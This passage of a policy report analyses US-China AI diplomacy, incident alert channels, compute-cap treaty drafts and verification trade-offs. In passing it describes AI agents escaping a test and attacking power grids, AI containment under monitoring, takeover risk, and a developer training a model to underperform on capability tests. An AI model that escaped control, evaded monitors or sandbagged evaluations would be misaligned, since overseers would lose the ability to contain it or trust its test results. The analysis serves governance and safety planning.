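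The talks began about two months later than Bessent had expected. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first dialogue had taken place within the trade consultations. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) described Bessent's 20 September meeting in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy. Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that might threaten national security. Only 12 days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation, which Beijing denied.

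Bessent and He meet often and are close to their presidents, which helps explain why the two countries agreed on a channel within a week of that meeting. But the trade talks also cover tariffs, and a negotiator who wants a concession on one subject can hold up another. Diplomats and security officials led the AI talks in 2024, and the agreement does not settle who will lead them now.

The September wording contains a more basic confusion about what to call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted next to the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence"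 for AI in general, but a later official who read the term in its usual sense might conclude that the channel covers only systems far more capable than people, which do not exist yet.

The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the September texts, the governments had promised only to exchange views on AI. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CISS has observed that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves American officials to define the dialogue.

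According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, amid new friction over chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same trip, Trump opposed strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hold back innovation with Xi's call for human control.

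The most concrete promise from Shenzhen, that military AI decisions should involve humans, is publicly known only from American officials. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it. It does report an agreement to draw up an "action plan", but for the relationship as a whole. China has not denied Bessent's account. Xi's words about human control are compatible with that account but commit China to much less.

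Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation may start without a human. Suppose an officer orders a swarm of drones to attack a port and the drones choose their own targets. The first version would forbid this unless a person took part in each choice, while the second would allow it because a person started the operation. Neither version defines "involved", which could mean approving every strike or watching a screen. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the promise would work.

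As of 6 December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### AI safety in parallel

These modest results fit a strategy that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He argues that each country should make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because that protects its own people. The two countries would talk to get better at this, and any binding agreement would be a bonus.

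Officials would warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or escaping human control. Track 2 groups could discuss less sensitive subjects. The United States has more experience in technical safety research, and China has more in regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from how Chinese regulators test models and write standards, though he does not want it to copy rules that Beijing also uses for censorship.

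Some of this exchange could help a rival build better AI, since a test for a dangerous ability can show how to create it. Sheehan's rule is to share what improves safety much more than capability. He would probably share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to argue about each case. If a method seemed too risky to share, they could limit the discussion to their general approach to testing.

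The second purpose of the talks is to learn how seriously the other side takes a risk. If Chinese officials said they test for loss of control, the Americans could not take their word for it, but a few hours of detailed questions would show whether anyone in the room had worked on the problem. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from trust in its intentions. Without it, each government will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

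There is probably enough common ground for such talks. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI, from governments and companies, in their original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas of how the two countries see the risks and propose to govern AI. Overlap in documents is a weak guide to behavior, since governments and companies both like to endorse safety, but it gives negotiators a list of subjects to start with.

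Sheehan wants to keep chip controls out of the dialogue, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Sheehan would walk away if China offered concessions on safety only in exchange for chips, because half-hearted concessions would not make AI safe. Keeping chip controls out will be hard, because China raised them in Geneva and the dialogue now meets within the trade talks.

In the lower-risk version of the earlier worked example, a race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and is worth 0.44 to the leader and −0.04 to the follower. If parallel safety work halves that risk and the race continues, the leader gets 0.90 × 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.62 and the follower gets 0.90 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.08. Both are better off without needing to trust each other. But an agreement to hold back and share control is worth only 0.50 to each, so the leader no longer wants one.

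Parallel work could therefore make a race safer and a later treaty less likely. That is worth accepting if the work really halves the risk, but not if it only makes officials feel safer. Sheehan admits that his approach may prove insufficient and says that governments would then have to adapt quickly. A government that follows it should decide in advance what evidence would count as failure, such as a serious accident or a year without any exchange of test methods.

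### What an alert would contain

The alert channel is the part of the September agreement closest to practical use. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had proposed some answers after the May summit.

They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system fails, is hacked, is used by a criminal or acts unexpectedly, and which threatens lives or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include thieves stealing a frontier model's weights and spreading them around the world, and a hijacked AI system attacking power grids in several countries. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not qualify, and neither would an attack that one government has traced to the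 other, which they would leave to other channels.

That last exclusion is hard to apply because tracing an attack can take weeks. When Chinese engineers first see an American AI system inside a power company's network, they will not know whether someone in Washington sent it. The channel is most useful at this point, so the rule should be to use it whenever the cause is in doubt.

Suppose a swarm of agents breaks out of a test at an American company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and starts attacking Chinese power companies. The developer would probably notice first. It would call CAISI, the government's AI testing office, which already has agreements with the main developers. CAISI's engineers would check the facts, and the State Department would notify Beijing. The State Department already runs the American center that has exchanged notices of missile tests with Moscow since 1988, so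 it knows how to staff a desk for such messages around the clock.

In Elmgren and Koh's plan, the Chinese Foreign Ministry would receive the message and pass it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They also consider making the regulator the main contact, since its staff would understand the message sooner. They want civilian agencies on both sides because military contacts are usually among the first to be disrupted in a political dispute.

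Each government would still have to choose an office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists nine American agencies and offices with a role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or conducting diplomacy on their risks. The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but it does not test AI models. China has a similar problem.

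A useful message would be short and technical. In this example, it would state when the agents escaped, which model they run on, which networks they are attacking and how, whether the company can still shut them down, and what the Chinese engineers should block. It would also name an engineer to call. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing a standard form on existing ones, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's common reporting framework for AI incidents. A standard form would also make translation faster, because both sides could agree on the terms in advance.

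The most important statement in the message would be that the US government did not order the attack. Beijing would have little reason to believe this, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The technical details can make the denial more credible, because an attacker would not want to reveal which machines it was using or how to stop them, and Chinese engineers could test that information within minutes.

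Most events would not be emergencies, and these need a slower route. Slides from a workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish continuous, two-way sharing of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents. Elmgren and Koh use the same distinction in their three-tier plan for the channel. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met their threshold for an emergency, because it did not obviously endanger lives or call for a large-scale response. It would still have been well worth describing to Chinese experts in routine exchanges, to warn them what their own companies' agents might do.

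### How alert lines fail

China has often left American calls unanswered. Elmgren and Koh report that nobody in Beijing picked up the hotline after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The line between the two defense ministries went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. China had not formally suspended the line, but it became unusable in 2022, when China canceled other military talks in protest.

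In those crises, Beijing was angry at Washington or had something to hide, and it used silence to send a message. An AI accident might be different, because the country that refuses the call could be the one under attack. But an accident during a quarrel over Taiwan would test the new channel when it was needed most. Elmgren and Koh think Xi's remark after the May summit, that the two countries should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels, may be a good sign.

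A line can also be too slow. The defense line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and a swarm of agents can spread through a network in far less time. Ordinary diplomatic messages can be too slow as well, and their readers may not understand the events described. Guessing wrong about whether an AI system is malfunctioning or attacking could be worse than having no information.

The government sending the information may not know enough either, because neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report AI incidents to their own government. Lim and Kok say the September plan lacks a role for companies. Elmgren and Koh admit this weakness but would start anyway, because the technology is advancing faster than governments build reporting systems.

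Treaty designers worry most about deliberate silence. The proposed alert channel is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide an accident can choose not to use it. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, and an alert line would not have changed that. A government also has reasons to stay quiet about an honest mistake, since an alert reveals that one of its developers lost control and may show a rival which defenses failed. A voluntary channel will therefore work best for accidents that the other side is about to discover on its own.

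Regular use would make several of these failures less likely. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose placing the channel inside a standing body modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. The body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterward. Industry representatives would join its working groups, partly filling the gap that Lim and Kok describe. The reviews could also encourage reporting, because each government would know that its rival would ask about any incident it had failed to report.

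A channel between two countries leaves out everyone else. If escaped agents attacked hospitals in India, India's government would learn nothing through it. The Chernobyl convention suggests that Washington and Beijing could remedy this by first testing a form and a procedure between themselves and then offering both to the UN. That would also partly answer the complaint about a closed club, with little burden on either country.

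Several first steps are small enough to take at the Miami summit. The two presidents could name the office at each end of the channel, adopt one definition of an incident in both languages, and order their staff to exchange a test message every week. They could also publish a single text of the military promise. None of this would limit anyone's AI or require a treaty. If one government refused to answer the test messages, its rival would learn early, and with little effort, how it might treat inspectors.

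## Choosing what to limit in a treaty

An alert channel leaves developers free to train any model they can afford. To restrain them, a treaty has to limit something that governments can define and count, such as the FLOP in a training run, the chips in a building, the abilities of a finished model or the research behind it. Three published drafts, all from private groups, not governments, combine these limits in different ways.

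### A fixed ceiling on training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest and shortest of these treaty proposals. Governments would ban any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who built or used a system trained with more than 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and information security. Governments would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they took.

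The ban would cover owning and using a system as well as building one. GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the cap allows, so OpenAI would have had to switch it off. The draft also defines FLOP in terms of 32-bit arithmetic. Developers now usually train with 16-bit numbers or smaller, so a company could argue that those operations do not count toward the cap.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoid both problems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. Their draft counts operations in any number format and lets people keep running existing models. New work would face four limits:

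| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New training | 10^24 FLOP | No run may exceed it |
| Further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | No run may exceed it |
| Monitored training | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval in advance |
| Unmonitored clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger groups of chips must be in declared facilities |

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The agency in charge could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

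Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who hid one could therefore evade the monitoring but would struggle to break the ban. The treaty would also limit further training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody can recall the open-weight models among these, but governments can make them harder to improve by limiting further training.

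Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually, because little time is gained if only a few hold back. They estimate that a US–China agreement that did not cover other countries would probably gain a couple of years, compared with about six months if the United States paused alone.

They do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six stages. In the first, the United States and China would make a joint declaration on AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. In the second, the two countries would open secure channels, describe their most important systems to each other once a year, and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth they would put the agreement into force. The fifth stage is for solving the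 problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for building it. September's alert channel belongs to the second stage, although the two governments have not issued the joint declaration from the first.

The draft acknowledges that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. Countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors would learn some secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers, and all this might last for decades. The draft accepts these drawbacks because it treats even a 10 percent chance of extinction as intolerable, so the case for it depends on the same disputed estimates of risk as the case for coordination in general.

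### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, proposes a managed slowdown instead of a long halt. Its *AI 2040* (2026), better known as Plan A, is a story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The lead author, Thomas Larsen, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

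Hamamoto (2026) summarizes the timeline in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their chips, starting with those that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and all new training stops while inspectors check the declarations. Training restarts in 2030 under a body called the Consortium, which most countries have joined. AI improves under supervision until 2035, when it matches the top human experts in every field, and a second pause begins. During this pause, researchers use expert-level AI assistants to work on alignment. In 2040 regulators gradually let developers move toward superintelligence.

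Between the pauses, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train their own models, but only in data centers that the other country could audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls these data centers "whitesites". The two governments would send all new chips there, trace the old ones through sales records and other clues, and move those there too. Alexander estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, while in the scenario each side could become confident that the other was hiding no more than about 1 percent. Models would have to stay below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount.

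The Consortium would also try to make progress come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because governments can't withdraw an algorithm the way they can shut down a data center. Companies would publish nearly all their research.

Plan A and the MIRI draft differ most on how long to wait. Alexander wants to finish within a decade or two, partly because arms-control agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might also gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university's computers do work that requires a giant data center today. During the wait, the world would still face nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

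Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, but governments can always end a longer one early. They also doubt that AI can safely do the alignment research, because an early system may not be able to solve the problem and a more capable one may be impossible to control.

Plan A deals with this through containment. The AIs would work in guarded data centers, watched by people and other AIs, with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Alexander says this would not hold a superintelligence, so the second pause has to start at the right level. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to predict when an AI will become dangerous.

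Five of Plan A's authors put the odds that governments will follow its advice between 3 and 15 percent. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimated that an attempt at the plan starting in 2029 would have a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25 percent for an all-out race. Lifland is confident that Plan A is better than racing, but not in the exact figures.

The three designs compare as follows:

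| | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | MIRI agreement (2025) | Plan A (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Building, owning and using systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI | New training above 10^24 FLOP; large clusters outside declared sites; research on better algorithms and chips | Training outside audited sites; capability, under a rising ceiling |
| Who must join | Open to all countries | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | The United States and China, then most of the world |
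| Who decides | A yearly conference of members, later an agency | The United States and China, each with a veto | Governments, bargaining case by case |
| How long it lasts | Until the agency has compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence would be safe | No fixed end, possibly decades | From 2029 to about 2040 |

### How a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms would steadily weaken the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the first two drafts. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay under the cap and reach a capability that once took about 36 times as much compute.

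The next table applies that pace to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last two columns show how much governments would have to tighten the MIRI draft's limits to keep capability from rising.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed today for the best result the fixed cap allows | Cap that would hold capability steady (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 |
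| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

After two years, inspectors would have to track every H100. Soon after, the limit would cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues do not know whether governments could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would not have stopped Anthropic from training them. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be a hundred times stricter, but with sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a developer could match those models under it within about 2.6 years. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the models'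 training compute had typically been too high. Negotiators who relied on such estimates would set the cap too high from the start.

Efficiency may improve more slowly under a treaty. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would stretch the 2.6 years to 4.2. The treaty would also restrict some of the experiments on large clusters that companies use to find better methods. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Some models also give better answers when they use more compute at inference, which a cap on training would not cover.

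Governments could keep lowering the cap, and Miotti's draft provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agency could lower the cap in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A deadlock would loosen the treaty a little every month, which would suit whichever government wanted looser limits. Negotiators could reverse this default by including a yearly reduction that applied unless both governments agreed to skip it.

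### Limiting capability, research or chips

Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing the model afterward is too late to prevent a dangerous one from being created, and a developer could cheat by training the model to do badly on the test.

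Tests are more useful for adjusting a compute cap. In the MIRI draft, the agency can test models trained under the cap and tighten the limits if the models are more capable than expected. Plan A makes capability the main limit, which is more workable when auditors and rival companies can see how each model is trained. The two countries would still have to agree on how to measure capability. A single score like Epoch's index would be simple to write into a treaty, but it could miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens.

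Limits on research would slow the gains in efficiency. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, on training across scattered chips, on chip manufacturing, and on more efficient AI chips. The agency would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. Scher and colleagues think research bans are normally a bad idea but see no alternative here.

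The United States has restricted ideas before. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. Courts never settled whether this was constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them with ordinary computers could look for an entirely new approach.

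Plan A would slow work on algorithms but still make the results public. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic called this a fatal gap, because somebody might publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The critic would let only researchers with a security clearance see advanced work. A member of the Plan A team replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them. Another participant pointed out that under the critic's scheme both governments would know about an efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

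Governments could also limit the number of chips. The MIRI draft allows a ceiling on yearly production, to stop a country from building up capacity before it leaves the agreement. One participant in the same discussion would make the supply of chips the main limit and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. That is plausible only if algorithms improve much more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. At the current pace, two years of better algorithms would offset a 36-fold cut in compute. A tight limit on chips would also hold back uses of AI that nobody objects to.

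A compute cap is still the best limit to start with, because inspectors can count chips and operations more easily than they can judge abilities or ideas. A cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from training new models as good as today's best for perhaps only two to four years, so negotiators should include the automatic yearly reduction from the start.

### Who would run the limits

Many proposals for an AI agency start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An inspectorate for AI would keep a register of data centers, visit them and report violations to governments. It would not own the data centers or develop AI.

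The agency in the MIRI draft, called the Coalition Technical Body, would have more power than that. It would review large training runs, keep the list of approved methods and decide which research to ban. The United States and China would appoint its director for a four-year term, and either country could veto its decisions. Giving one agency all these powers would let it react quickly to new methods but make it harder for governments to accept.

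A joint laboratory would bring scientists from several countries together to study powerful AI and how to control it. Miotti's draft combines this with inspection. Countries that joined would promise to negotiate over creating an agency to check compliance, do research and adjust the cap. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that superintelligence would be safe. Inspectors who worked beside researchers would understand the technology better. But the agency would be judging its own research, and its scientists might be eager to build what they had been studying.

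A multinational monopoly would be the only organization in the world allowed to train models above the cap. Member countries would close any rival project or merge it into the monopoly, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have put every dangerous atomic plant under one authority. This would end the race among the members, but it would also take business away from private companies and concentrate power. Plan A would instead spread frontier AI among dozens of companies in many countries so that they can watch one another.

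The two countries could create an inspectorate first and leave the other two for later. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project might be one condition for lifting the restrictions they propose, so joint work would come last.

### Settling disagreements

An inspectorate can report a problem, but governments also need a way to decide what to do about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, argues that Plan A has no such procedure. Its main example comes from the scenario itself. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban.

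The essay objects that an agreement is supposed to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes does. Rules matter even more under Plan A because each country could destroy much of the other's compute, so governments would want to know how to settle a dispute before it went that far.

A member of the Plan A team replied that the group had debated how much structure to include. The member said that even loose bargaining would be a big improvement on the status quo, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic thinks the plan lacks a tiebreaker because one that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa.

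The MIRI draft does have a procedure, but it requires the United States and China to agree, so it cannot break a deadlock either. During a deadlock, a new method remains banned from large training runs, because those runs may use only methods on the approved list and either government can veto an addition. The Chinese company's method would therefore have stayed off limits in large runs until both governments accepted it, and the presidents would have had less to argue about. However, each government could also block a harmless discovery just because it came from the other side.

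### Whether China would want it, and what governments could see

The same critic doubts that China would want Plan A. China leads the United States in making batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. Its leaders may not believe that falling eight months behind in AI would ruin them, and may see no need for such an invasive deal. The Plan A team replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States would want one more. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the follower gains more from shared control than the leader. But both governments have to want the deal at the same time, and by the team's reasoning only the country that is behind has a strong reason to.

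Registering chips and tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence first, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. This answer would persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because others would see the state gaining new powers with little in return.

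*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the concern that Plan A would give inspectors physical access to nearly everything people ask AI to do, at a time when AI runs most of the economy. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about as many as in one large Chinese data center today, would serve consumers under a full promise to keep no records. Another 100 million would come with a weaker promise.

The team replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. It also said that Plan A would still work if people could use a much larger share of AI privately. This concession is important because it means inspectors could enforce the limits on training without reading most people's conversations with AI.

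## Deciding what to show a rival

When two governments agree on any limit, each must show the other enough to prove it is complying, but what it shows may help the other attack it or copy its work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains why states seldom limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so. A state could dispel fear of cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere, so that fear alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare. States refuse such inspections because they would reveal more than whether the state is complying.

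### When a deal is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. The watching state offers better terms in their disputes in return for restraint, and withdraws the offer if it catches the other cheating. This deters cheating if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a secret effort in a given period, λ is the chance that the effort produces the new weapon in that period, and k is its cost. S is the value both sides gain by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period.

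Suppose δ is close to 1, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.2. If a secret effort has a 20 percent chance of success per period, monitoring must have at least a 38 percent chance of exposing it. If the weapon is slower to build and the chance of success is 10 percent, an 11 percent chance of exposure is enough. A state whose spies and satellites would expose 20 percent of such efforts could therefore limit the slower weapon without its rival's help, but not the faster one.

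A deal to limit the fast weapon would require the rival to accept monitoring. The monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

If monitoring perfectly revealed whether the other side was complying, and revealed nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state that discovered cheating would be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. Deals are less likely in Gan's model because monitoring can cost more than countries will pay, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat its cost as negligible next to the cost of arming. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must be open to a deal before enforcement matters.

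### Palaces, battleships and a factory gate

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

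Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, since a factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain refused inspections partly because it feared France would discover that British stocks of war material were dangerously low and stop believing British promises of protection.

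The trade-off eased in the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them in its own most sensitive plants. Negotiators settled for less access, and American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

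The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off matters in important cases. It is harder to know how often the trade-off decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman argue that full inspections might have prevented the Iraq war, but this holds only if Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power. Iraq also shows how easily a government can misread a refusal of inspections. If China barred inspectors from a data center, it might be hiding a training run or protecting a surveillance system that runs in the same building.

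### What each fact about AI gives away

*Verification for International AI Governance* finds that the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant detail comes with it, and what the rival's spies already know. Frontier AI varies widely on all three:

| What a state shows | What it proves | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The most AI work those chips could do | Its capacity in a crisis |
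| Location of chips | That the declared chips exist, once inspectors find them | Targets for bombs and hackers |
| Size of training runs | Whether declared runs stay under a cap | How efficient its methods are |
| Test results | What one model did on those tests | Weaknesses, and which abilities are within reach |
| Incidents | That the developer notices failures and admits them | Which defenses failed |
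| Training methods | How developers made the model | Much of the lead |
| Model weights | Nearly everything about what one model can do | The model itself |

The number of chips is especially sensitive for China, because a full count could show Washington how many had arrived despite export controls. Their location is sensitive for any military that depends on them. Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so a government gives away little by declaring those. It can also help protect secret work by keeping commercial AI in separate buildings.

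A rival that knows how good a model is can learn a lot from the size of its training run, even though that figure looks harmless. For example, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the chips at Horinger could perform that many operations in about two weeks. A Chinese planner could conclude that China's developers lack methods more than chips, at least for a single training run.

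Test results are a better place to start, because they bear directly on how dangerous a model is and a rival with access to the model can repeat the tests. But they do not rule out that the developer has a stronger model. The most detailed results on pathogens or hacking should stay private. A government should be slowest to reveal training methods and weights, because it cannot take them back.

### What American companies already disclose

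Frontier companies usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, when they release a model, and they choose what to include. *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, an independent review, notes that OpenAI's report on that model lacks many things that Anthropic's reports contain. Incident reporting also depends heavily on the companies. IFP wants Congress to legislate on it and to protect whistleblowers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts such protection as a means of verification, because employees can confirm or contradict their employers' claims.

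Outside evaluators see more than the public does, on terms that vary. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and request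 delays in publication.

METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic when they published a report on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

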